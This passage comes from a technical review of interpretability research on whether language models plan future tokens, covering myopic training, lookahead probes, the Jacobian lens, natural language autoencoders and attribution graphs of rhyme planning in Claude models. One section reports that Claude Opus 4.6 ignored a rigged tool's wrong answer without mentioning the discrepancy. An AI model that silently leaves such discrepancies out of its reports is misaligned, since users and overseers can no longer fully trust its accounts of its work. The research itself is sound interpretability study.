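The language experiment used tiny transformers trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss over ten random seeds was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This means the ordinary models typically gave the correct token a probability of 8.0%, and the myopic ones 3.7%.

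Probes for common parts of speech and grammatical roles, such as noun or subject, did about equally well on myopically trained models and ordinary ones. In the ordinary models, the direct signal influenced these features more than pre-caching did at all four layers.

The exception was a token's position in the original story, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The models saw only random excerpts of 64 tokens, so they had to infer the position from the content. In the two middle layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than the direct signal did. Pre-caching's influence began partway through training, which suggests that a circuit using the feature formed then.

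Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching and simple syntax doesn't. The claim about syntax is well supported. Their evidence for the claim about coherent text is the difference in loss, which shows that myopic models predict stories much worse but doesn't show what those models get wrong. Position in the story is the only non-grammatical feature they tested, and it can hardly account for a gap this large.

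### Why the gap is so much larger than in GPT-2

The myopia gap here is 0.76, compared with 0.12 for GPT-2. Both experiments used 64-token texts and models trained from random weights, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | MS MARCO passages | Children's stories |
| Training texts | 4.6 million, seen once | 256,000, seen four times |
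| Training steps | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Size of hidden state | 768 | 128 |
| Where the gradient stops | Before the key and value matrices | After the key and value matrices |
| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |

The two methods of myopic training stop the gradient in different places, which is probably important. Wu and colleagues let the error at a later position improve the matrices that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values. In Rofin and colleagues' version, these matrices learn only when a position attends to itself. A position gains little by copying information it already has, so the matrices get poor training in what to copy from, for example, an earlier mention of a character's name. The queries and the matrix that processes a head's output can still adapt, and a myopic model trained this way did solve Majority. But it has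 a disadvantage that myopic GPT-2 didn't have, so the gap between it and an ordinarily trained model reflects both the loss of pre-caching and poorer retrieval of information from earlier positions.

One could defend the stricter version by arguing that a position also produces its key for the benefit of later positions. The two gaps would then measure slightly different things, and the larger one would not contradict the smaller.

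Wu and colleagues found that the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards, which if anything suggests that a network with less than a million parameters outside its vocabulary tables should have a small gap. But the trend may not hold for networks that small. Without pre-caching, a position has to redo work that earlier positions could have done for it, and a network with four narrow layers has little capacity to do so.

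The text may matter too. A children's story repeats the same few names and objects, so a model can gain a lot by retrieving them well from earlier sentences. The short training run may also exaggerate the gap if myopic models learn more slowly. Neither paper trained one model with both versions of the cut, the simplest way to find out how much of the difference comes from the method.

### Measuring pre-caching in a finished model

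Tracing a feature through training requires two complete training runs, which is too expensive for a large model. Rofin and colleagues therefore devised a measure that needs only the finished one. They remove a feature at one position and compare the model's predictions on the same text with and without it. Let $d_1$ be the change in the prediction of the next token, $d_2$ the change for the token after that, and so on. They measure each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The ratio for a feature with direction $w$ is

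$$Q(w) = \frac{d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + \dots}{d_1}$$

Suppose removing one feature changes the next prediction by 0.10 and the two after it by 0.03 and 0.02. The ratio of its later effects to its immediate effect is $0.05/0.10 = 0.5$, so it mainly helps predict the next token. If removing another feature changes the next prediction by 0.01 and the two after it by 0.06 and 0.02, its ratio is $0.08/0.01 = 8$.

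The ratio estimates how strongly the pre-caching signal would act on the feature compared with the direct signal. If removing a feature makes a prediction worse, training on that prediction would push the model to restore the feature. For small changes, the strength of this push is proportional to how much worse the prediction gets. The derivation also assumes that the model fits its data perfectly.

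They applied this to Gemma 2 2B, using features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network much like a transcoder except that it re-expresses a hidden state instead of an MLP's computation. They took features at layer 15, chose texts that strongly activated each one, and tracked the effects of removing it over a window of ten tokens. They dropped features with little effect on anything, which left 14,565.

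Features at both extremes mostly concerned code or formal structure. The feature with the highest ratio, about 13,700, was for class and method definitions in programs, and a feature for colons and other punctuation was also in the top ten. The features with the lowest ratios included one for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages (0.002) and one for the article "An" (0.011). Features for ordinary subjects such as poverty or legal prohibitions tended to have ratios of roughly 0.1 to 1.

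As a check on the pattern, a language model labeled each feature as formal or not from a short description. One standard deviation corresponded to a factor of about 5.1 in $Q$ for formal features and 3.4 for the others. Strengthening high-$Q$ features also made Gemma write more code and punctuation, but strengthening low-$Q$ features did not.

It makes sense that code would need pre-caching, since a program's structure determines what has to come many tokens later. But if the next token is almost certain, as it often is in code, removing a feature can hardly change its probability, so $d_1$ is close to zero and the ratio is enormous. A ratio in the thousands may therefore reflect the next token's predictability as much as the feature's effect on later tokens. Rofin and colleagues also averaged the ratio over several texts, and a single extreme text can dominate such an average.

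### Whether the result favours breadcrumbs

Other researchers had shown that a simple probe can predict tokens several places ahead from one hidden state. If pre-caching explains this lookahead, the features with the highest $Q$ should contribute most to it.

To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps from Gemma's hidden state to later tokens, up to five places ahead, on ordinary text from the Pile. They then calculated how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions each map mainly used. This alignment correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance, so features that mostly serve later positions contributed less to linear lookahead. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that lookahead comes from similarities between the features needed at different positions rather than from implicit planning.

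The result counts against the idea that pre-caching is the main source of this kind of lookahead. Pre-cached information doesn't have to describe future words. For example, a feature that encodes "the previous token was A" is useful to later positions and would have a high $Q$, but it doesn't indicate what any later token will be.

The further inference, that a feature with a direct origin is not part of a plan, is much weaker. A feature that represents a later word in order to shape the words before it must affect the next token, and this lowers its $Q$. In the bookkeeping sentence, for example, the "accountant" feature makes a model write "an". Suppose that removing this feature changes the prediction of the article by 0.4 and the prediction of the noun by 0.3. Its ratio is then 0.75, an ordinary value in the middle of the range, even though the feature meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's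 conditions for planning.

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, Gemma 2 2B, and found it in 13 of 60 programming tasks. Their definition requires that subtracting a feature change the next token. A search for high $Q$ would tend to miss features that meet this requirement, because their effect on the next token isn't negligible.

Averaging can also hide planning. A linear map trained on ordinary text learns whatever helps most often, such as the topic or common phrases. Places where planning would help, such as the end of a line of verse, are rare in the Pile and have little effect on the map. A few dozen planning features among more than 14,000 would barely change the correlation either. Researchers can find such planning by choosing their prompts. Maar and colleagues steered 23 open models towards a different answer at the end of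 a question, and in all of them this also changed the choice between "a" and "an" before the answer.

Gemma 2 2B may also be too small for some kinds of planning. Ma and Rui found that information about the coming rhyme becomes concentrated at the line break only in larger models, so its absence from a model with 2 billion parameters would be weak evidence about larger ones.

$Q$ measures how the finished model uses a feature, which may not be why the model learned it. A model may first learn a feature because it helps at later positions and only then start using it to predict the next token, or the reverse. In the TinyStories models, the influence of pre-caching on the position feature changed during training, and a measurement taken only at the end would not have shown this. The ratio also compares only direct learning and pre-caching. It leaves out circuit sharing, which in Othello probably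 contributed more than pre-caching to the model's representation of squares that didn't affect the next move.

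## Decoding later words from hidden states

Training experiments help explain why a model would store information for later, but they show little about what a particular hidden state contains. To find out, researchers take the vector from a single position and layer and try to predict from it which words the model will write later.

The simplest decoder is already part of the model. After the last layer, a transformer multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step to a state $h$ from an earlier layer:

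$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is often readable in late layers and mostly noise in early ones, where the model stores information in a different form. The matrix is also meant to produce the next token, so reading a token several places ahead usually requires a decoder made for that purpose.

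### Reading a few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues tried several such decoders on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The simplest were linear maps trained to predict a later token from one hidden state. Another method inserted the state into the model's run on an unrelated prompt and let the model continue writing. If the continuation matched what the model would have written after the original text, the information must have come from the inserted state. The researchers then improved this method by training the prompt to make the model write out as much of the state's content as possible.

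The trained prompt worked best. At the best layer, it recovered the model's own later predictions more than 48% of the time, well above a baseline that relied on which tokens commonly follow one another.

A single state can therefore hold a lot of information about the next few tokens. Some of this is probably recall. After processing "Martin Luther", a model may retrieve the rest of the name all at once, and a decoder would then find both "King" and "Jr." in the same state. Pal and colleagues did not describe their finding as planning.

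### Predicting a whole answer or paragraph

Dong, Zhou and colleagues looked much further ahead in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025). They trained simple probes to predict attributes of the whole answer from the prompt's hidden states, before the model had written anything. These attributes included the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps, the character a story would feature and the model's choice in a multiple-choice question. The probes succeeded, and the researchers took this as evidence that models plan their responses.

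Hanna and Ameisen don't accept decoding alone as evidence of planning. They argue that most work of this kind looks for evidence of a goal inside the model, when planning also requires reasoning about how to reach it.

A probe can predict the length of an answer from a hidden state even if the model has not planned that length. Requests for one-word translations get shorter answers than requests for essays. A model has to represent the kind of request to predict even the first word of its answer, and a probe can estimate the length from that. Distinguishing long from short answers to very similar requests would be stronger evidence of planning. Even then, one would have to change the hidden state and see whether the length changed to test whether the model uses that information.

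The choice of a character in a story is harder to explain this way, because several characters could fit the same prompt. But if a model nearly always picks a fox when the prompt mentions a forest, a probe can predict "fox" from "forest".

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov and colleagues, 2025) tried to reconstruct a paragraph from a model's hidden state just before the model began generating it. In small models, this recovered about as much information as five or more tokens of the coming text would provide. Five tokens are often enough to identify a paragraph's topic, but rarely enough to show what the paragraph says about that topic. The result is consistent with a model that represents the topic in advance and works out the content as it generates the text.

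### Ordinary text as a control

Ma and Rui tested their probes on ordinary text before applying them to couplets, because finding a rhyme word in a hidden state would be unremarkable if hidden states generally contained words far in advance. They took 1,200 passages from the Pile, had three models continue them, and stored the hidden states. For every layer and several distances $k$, they trained a linear probe to predict the token $k$ places ahead. They counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five predictions.

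Accuracy fell steadily with distance and only matched the word-frequency baseline at eight tokens. This held at every layer in all three models. With about 21,000 test tokens, the uncertainty was about half a percentage point.

The baseline is hard to beat. Its five fixed guesses are often right because commas, full stops and words such as "the" make up a large share of any text. A state could contain the topic of the next sentence without helping a probe predict whether the eighth token will be "the" or a comma. The control shows that these probes can't identify the exact token at that distance, but it doesn't rule out vaguer information like that in *ParaScopes*.

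The probes may also have had too little training data. Each has a separate set of weights for every token in the vocabulary, so with 150,000 tokens and a hidden state of 5,000 numbers, it has 750 million weights. Judging by the size of the test set, each probe had around 100,000 training examples. However, the couplet probes did far better over a similar distance with only 1,000 examples. Rhyme words are easier to predict, since the first line narrows the choice to a few dozen, but a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

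### Decoders that do the work themselves

When a model always writes its most probable token, the prompt and the weights determine its entire continuation. A powerful enough decoder could therefore take a hidden state that only summarises the prompt and compute the continuation itself. It would predict later words accurately even if the model had not yet computed them.

This is why researchers prefer simple decoders such as linear probes, which can do little computation of their own. But a linear probe can learn about the task from its training data. If most couplets whose first line ends in "night" have a second line ending in "light", a probe can learn to output "light" whenever it detects "night". Ma and Rui also warn that a flexible enough probe can become accurate by memorising its training answers.

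The tuned lens, for example, uses one linear map per layer, trained to predict the model's final output from an intermediate state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a question whose answer was "red", which the model reached by first identifying the planet Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the network onwards and mostly missed Mars. The researchers think the lens had learned to infer what kind of word the answer would be and to output the most likely word of that kind.

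A decoder like this makes the answer seem to be present earlier than it is, but it makes a coming rhyme seem to be present later than it is. At the line break of a couplet, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing about the rhyme and output blank space instead, because it is trained only to predict the next token.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens to avoid training a predictor. It measures how much a small change to a hidden state would change what the model writes at that position or a later one.

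They begin with a hidden state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, and calculate how a small change to it would alter the final-layer state at position $i$ and every later position $j$. The answer for each pair of positions is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\; i,\; j \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},j}}{\partial h_{\ell,i}}\right]$$

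This gives one matrix per layer. To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last step:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big)$$

The output is a ranking of the vocabulary. The top tokens are those that such a state would, on average, make the model more likely to write. The calculation also gives each token its own direction in the hidden state, so researchers can strengthen or remove a word as well as read it.

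Because the lens averages effects across positions, it doesn't indicate *when* the model will write a word. Suppose that strengthening a direction raises the score of "rabbit" by 0 at the current position, 0.1 at the next and 0.5 at the one after that. The average is 0.2, and it would be the same if the effects came in the reverse order. Gurnee and colleagues also tried using only the effect on the current position and got broadly similar results. The lens can therefore show that a state favours a word, but finding how far ahead the word is requires comparing the state's position with where the word appears.

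#### A rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed its last word, "fight".

To test whether the model used this, they exchanged "fight" for "light" inside the hidden states. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the directions for these words. The amount of each word in a state $h$ is $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. If $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$, the altered state is

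$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The swap exchanges the amounts of "fight" and "light" in a hidden state and leaves everything else unchanged. For example, a state with 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" would end up with 1 of "fight" and 5 of "light". After the swap, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

The change from "coming" to "morning" is more interesting because the model writes this word before the rhyme. A representation of the later word influenced an earlier one, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning requires. But the researchers made the swap at every position, including the one from which the model predicted "coming". Because "light" and "morning" are closely associated, strengthening "light" at that position could favour "morning" directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model chose its rhyme at the start of the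 line and relied on the stored choice from then on.

This example is also a single couplet. On a larger set of poetry prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the expected word much higher at the line break than the logit lens did. This is better evidence that the hidden states there regularly contain information about the word, but it doesn't show what effect that information has.

#### Words held for longer

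Another experiment shows that a word can stay in a model's hidden states without affecting the output until the context calls for it. The researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought in its hidden states and asked it to report what it noticed. They then added the direction for a word, such as "lightning", to the states at the user's message. In most trials the model named the word when it reported the thought but not before, even though the direction had been present from the start.

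The researchers implanted the word, so this shows what the network can do with such a state, not what it does unprompted. But when they implanted nothing in the same setup, the lens still showed "elephant", the model's most likely answer, at a comma in the user's message.

Chat training seems to make this kind of early preparation more common. Gurnee and colleagues compared a chat model with the base model Anthropic had trained it from. In nine prompts, a user mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical. Both models replied with sympathy, but while they were still reading the message, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked much higher in the chat model's hidden states than in the base model's. The base model mostly represented these words only once its reply began.

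One possible reason is that a chat model no longer has to predict what the user will write. The researchers suggest it can use its hidden states at those positions for its own reply instead. This would be a form of pre-caching, since the computation would help only later predictions. But the words may equally describe the user's situation, and the researchers didn't test whether removing them changed the reply.

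### Words that are present without being planned

A decoder can find a later word for reasons unrelated to planning. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and applied the Jacobian lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any of the middle layers. When a list came from a single category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words were present after the model had read only the first few.

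The researchers had written the lists, so the model couldn't have planned them. After reading "shark", it represented related words such as "whale" and "fish", some of which happened to appear later in the list. Scoring the lens's output against the rest of the list would therefore have appeared to show lookahead over dozens of tokens. When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present in the hidden state at any one comma.

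Hidden states can also contain correct information that has no effect on the text. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed the word "Spanish" whatever the task was. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the states at the question. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

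A probe for the language of the coming text would have succeeded here, and it would have found a representation that the model uses for some tasks. But the continuation didn't depend on that representation. The model presumably took the language from the passage itself or from another representation that the swap didn't change. The same could be true of many of the attributes that Dong and colleagues decoded. Ma and Rui found a similar result for rhymes in most open models, where the rhyme could be decoded at the line break but the representation there had almost no effect on the output.

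Failing to decode information from a hidden state doesn't show that the model lacks it, either. To wrap text at a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how long the current line is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer from "46" to "65". The same swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines, so the model tracks line length in a form that the lens can't detect when wrapping text.

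The lens is also limited to single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and a plan for the structure of a sentence might not appear at all. In roughly the first third of the network, its output is mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers lack this kind of content or the method fails there.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's other new decoder writes sentences instead of ranking single words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this decoder, which consists of two copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives a hidden state and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to reproduce the original state.

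The two train together. The reconstructor learns to reduce its error, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - \hat{h} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the original state and $\hat h$ the reconstruction. If a state contains "rabbit" and the description leaves it out, the reconstruction should be worse. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the states.

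This method needs no labels, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. However, both networks first needed some ordinary training, because without it the verbaliser wrote nonsense. For this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and list the features a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbaliser therefore began by imitating descriptions full of expectations about upcoming text, which makes it prone to mention future words even when the hidden state doesn't contain them. Later training should discourage this only to the extent that such guesses make reconstruction worse.

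#### An answer computed before a tool returned it

One case has good support from a second method. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and then used its own answer. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still processing the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both that earlier result and the tool's output, but the earlier result had more influence.

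The model had thus stored an answer at one point in the text and used it after writing a tool call and reading the reply. This is a clearer case of preparation than most decoding results, because the graph links the stored information to the output. But the model did not need to plan the words in between, and there was an obvious reason to start on the problem as soon as it appeared.

#### The rabbit couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

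Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the couplet about the carrot. At the line break, the description of Opus 4.6's hidden state repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and suggested endings with "rabbit" and "habit". It also referred to a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt.

Inventions like this are common. When the researchers checked descriptions of ordinary text, they found many false details, although most were related to the real subject. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several neighbouring positions. The same checks can't establish whether the model was "thinking of" a rabbit, because they only test claims about the text.

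The verbaliser also has all the abilities of Opus 4.6, so it could have come up with "rabbit" itself from a state that encoded only a carrot, the words "grab it" and the need for a rhyme. This is the problem of the powerful decoder again, and it is much harder to avoid here than with a linear probe.

To test whether the state influenced the rhyme, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, $\Delta$, gave them a direction for steering, which they added to the state at the line break, in one layer:

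$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the change relative to the state. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, the model never ended the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

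Unlike the swap in Sonnet 4.5, this edit changed only the line break, so information at that position can reach the end of the line. But neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". If the edit had simply replaced one planned rhyme with another, the new ending should have rhymed too. The added vector was large, at half the length of the state, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have made the model more likely to write "mouse" in general.

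They also replaced the state at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited description. This had no effect in Opus 4.6. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not survive reconstruction. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located that model's planning.

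## Tracing a planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from the word "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet to find which earlier computations had led the model to write it. Probes and lenses, by contrast, read one hidden state at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts by building an interpretable substitute for the model's MLPs.

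### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder, a single transcoder that covers every MLP in the model. At each layer $\ell$, it reads the hidden state $x^{(\ell)}$ and computes how active each feature is, $f^{(\ell)}$. It then estimates the MLP's output, $m^{(\ell)}$, from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$f^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)}\, x^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \hat m^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k\to\ell)} f^{(k)}$$

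JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell} \big\lVert \hat m^{(\ell)} - m^{(\ell)} \big\rVert^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\ell,\,i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{(\ell)} \rVert\, f_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The first sum measures how inaccurate the copies are. The second roughly counts the features in use, because tanh is 0 for an inactive feature and close to 1 for a strongly active one. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and using fewer features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 on average were active at each token.

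An ordinary transcoder covers only one layer. Models often strengthen the same concept over several layers, which a set of single-layer transcoders represents as a long chain of nearly identical features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a path with seven steps of Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The result is much easier to read, but it may hide steps the model takes.

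### Building an attribution graph

If the copies replaced the MLPs without any correction, small errors would build up from layer to layer. On a set of prompts that left out easy tokens, a small 18-layer test model with the copies matched the original's next-token prediction only half the time. For each prompt, the researchers add back whatever the copies got wrong, as "error nodes", and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

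With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is easy to calculate. It equals the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and the total input $z_t$ to a feature $t$ is the sum of all such influences:

$$z_t = \sum_s f_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a feature that promotes the output "rabbit" receives 3 from a rabbit feature at the line break, 1.5 from features for animals and 0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 5, and the line-break feature supplies 60% of that. The attribution graph contains these influences for every active feature, so researchers can trace them from the output back to the prompt. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove about 90% of the nodes and group similar features by hand. Removing the nodes reduces the share of the behavior that the graph explains by about 20%.

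The graph omits information that matters for planning. Error nodes have no inputs and no readable meaning, so an effect that comes from one can't be traced any further back. They aren't rare, since the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error on Haiku was 21.7%.

The graph also doesn't show why an attention head attended to an earlier position, only what it copied from there. When Haiku completed a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traced the name to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show that the model found it by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before. Likewise, a poem's graph can show that information from the line break reached the last word, but not how the model came to use it at the right moment.

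A graph describes the substitute model, which may compute the same output differently from Haiku. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) showed this problem in a toy model whose true computation was known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths, encouraged by the penalty on active features. A graph is therefore better evidence of which features matter than of how many steps lie between them. Lindsey and colleagues treated their graphs as hypotheses and tested them by changing features in Haiku itself.

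### From "it" to "rabbit"

Haiku completed the carrot couplet by choosing the most likely token each time. The graph for "rabbit" begins at "it", the last word of the first line. Features active at "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". These rhyme features then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. When the model reached "starving", those features strengthened others that promote "rabbit" as the next token. The full graph also contains features for words with the "ab" sound of "grab".

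The features for candidate words are also active outside planning. For example, the "green" feature used in later experiments is active when the model reads that word in many contexts, including when it is misspelled. Haiku apparently represents a word it is going to write much as it represents a word it has just read.

This makes the candidates easy to recognise but also ambiguous. The feature for "rabbit" might be active only because rabbits are associated with carrots. "Habit" is harder to explain this way, because its only obvious link to the first line is the rhyme.

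### Changing the last word

In the first experiments, the researchers held the words "His hunger was like a starving" fixed, changed features at the line break, and measured the probability of each ending. To suppress a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its original value, usually −10. This pushes the model away from a word and is a much stronger change than removing the feature. To inject a feature, they activated an inactive one, also at high strength.

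| Change at the line break | Likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | rat 6%, bandit 3%, savage 3% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

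Suppressing "rabbit" made the model end the line with "habit" almost every time, even though a starving habit makes little sense. This suggests that the model held "habit" as an alternative. "Green" fits badly after "like a starving", and in two of the three endings listed, the model wrote another word before "green".

The experiments on rhyme show that the line break also stores a sound. Without the "it" rhyme, the model still named an animal, since one naturally follows "like a starving". With an "ee" rhyme, it named an animal with that sound. It could have chosen "chimpanzee" at the last moment by combining the stored sound with the preceding words. The line break can therefore influence a rhyme without specifying a word, and the last word may be partly planned and partly improvised.

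### An effect only at the line break

The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each position in turn. The probability of "green" rose only when they intervened at the line break.

Suppression probably couldn't do much elsewhere, because the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active only at the line break. The injection is more informative. Adding "green" had no effect even at "starving", immediately before the last word. This may be because the feature represents the word or concept, while separate features, like those that promote "rabbit" in the graph, turn it into output. The network would then take its planned ending from the line break, and the same feature would have no effect in other places.

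This is the best evidence in the study that the plan has a definite location, but it comes from a single poem. Jacopin, who didn't find the same location in small open models, points out that the paper doesn't report the steering strength for this experiment. If the injection was too weak, the experiment might have missed effects at other positions.

### How "rabbit" led to "like"

The researchers made a second graph, for the word "like", to test whether the plan also influenced earlier words in the line or the model improvised them. "Like" comes three words before "rabbit".

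This graph contained the same "rabbit" features at the line break. They activated comparison features, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a" and which made "like" more probable. Other features represented the approaching end of a rhyming line and phrases that end in a noun.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". Hunger can simply be a habit, so the new ending did not need a simile, and the model changed the grammar of the line to suit it.

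This is good evidence for backward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. It is stronger than the swap of "fight" for "light" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because "like" has no close association with rabbits and the suppressed features were active only at the line break. A weaker explanation remains possible, since any active representation of an animal might make a comparison more likely, whether or not that animal was the planned last word of the line.

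### Rewriting the whole line

The researchers repeated the interventions and had Haiku write the entire second line 500 times for each, to see how the plan affects a line from its first word. This time they sampled from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token.

| Change at the line break | Most common last words |
|---|---|
| None | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22%, addict 3% |
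| Suppress "rabbit" | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2%, regret 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | it 30%, then many words at about 1% each |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

"Rabbit" was only the third most common ending when the model was free to vary the line. A third of the lines ended in "it", as in "A tasty treat, he was gonna stab it". This is an easy way to rhyme with "grab it", and the features for "rabbit" and "habit" don't explain these endings.

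Suppressing "rabbit" also had a less clear effect than in the earlier experiments. Anthropic's summary describes the model as switching to a different planned rhyme, and the model did write "habit" when it had to continue from "His hunger was". When it wrote whole lines, however, "habit" fell from 34% to 26%, while "it" rose from 34% to 44%. With 500 lines in each condition, the fall in "habit" is probably not due to chance. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" may overlap because the words share most of their letters and sounds, in which case strongly suppressing one would also weaken the other.

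Injecting "green" had the largest effect. The model wrote lines that led up to the word, such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". But some lines with other endings also mentioned the colour, including one that ended "green and not red". So the injection made the idea of green more prominent as well as giving the line an ending. Counting how often "green" appeared earlier in the line would help separate the two effects, but the published percentages cover only the last word of each line.

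With the "it" rhyme suppressed, the model ended the line with words such as "blabber" and "grabber". These words share the "ab" sound of "grab", which is consistent with the first graph, where that sound has separate features. The model seems to have had several partial rhymes available, and removing one made others more influential.

### Words that break the rhyme

To test whether the effect extended beyond the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Two words in 25 poems make 50 cases, which would put the true rate roughly between 55% and 80%.

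The injected word, "green" or "rabbit", didn't have to suit the poem. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku originally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote a line about the path of "a lone white rabbit". In a poem whose first line introduced a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green" when "green" was injected.

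These lines mostly make sense and build up to the injected word, but they don't rhyme. The model evidently doesn't check the stored word against the rhyme again, or the check is too weak to overcome a strong injection. Once the word is at the line break, later positions tend to use it even if it doesn't rhyme.

In one of the published successes for injecting the "rabbit" feature, the line ends in "hare" instead ("Soft and slow like a timid hare"). "Hare" doesn't rhyme with the first line either, so rhyme can't explain the substitution. The injected feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word, and the model can produce another name for the animal at the end of the line.

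The 70% figure measures how reliably Haiku follows a word that someone else has put at the line break, not how often Haiku puts one there itself.

### How far the result extends

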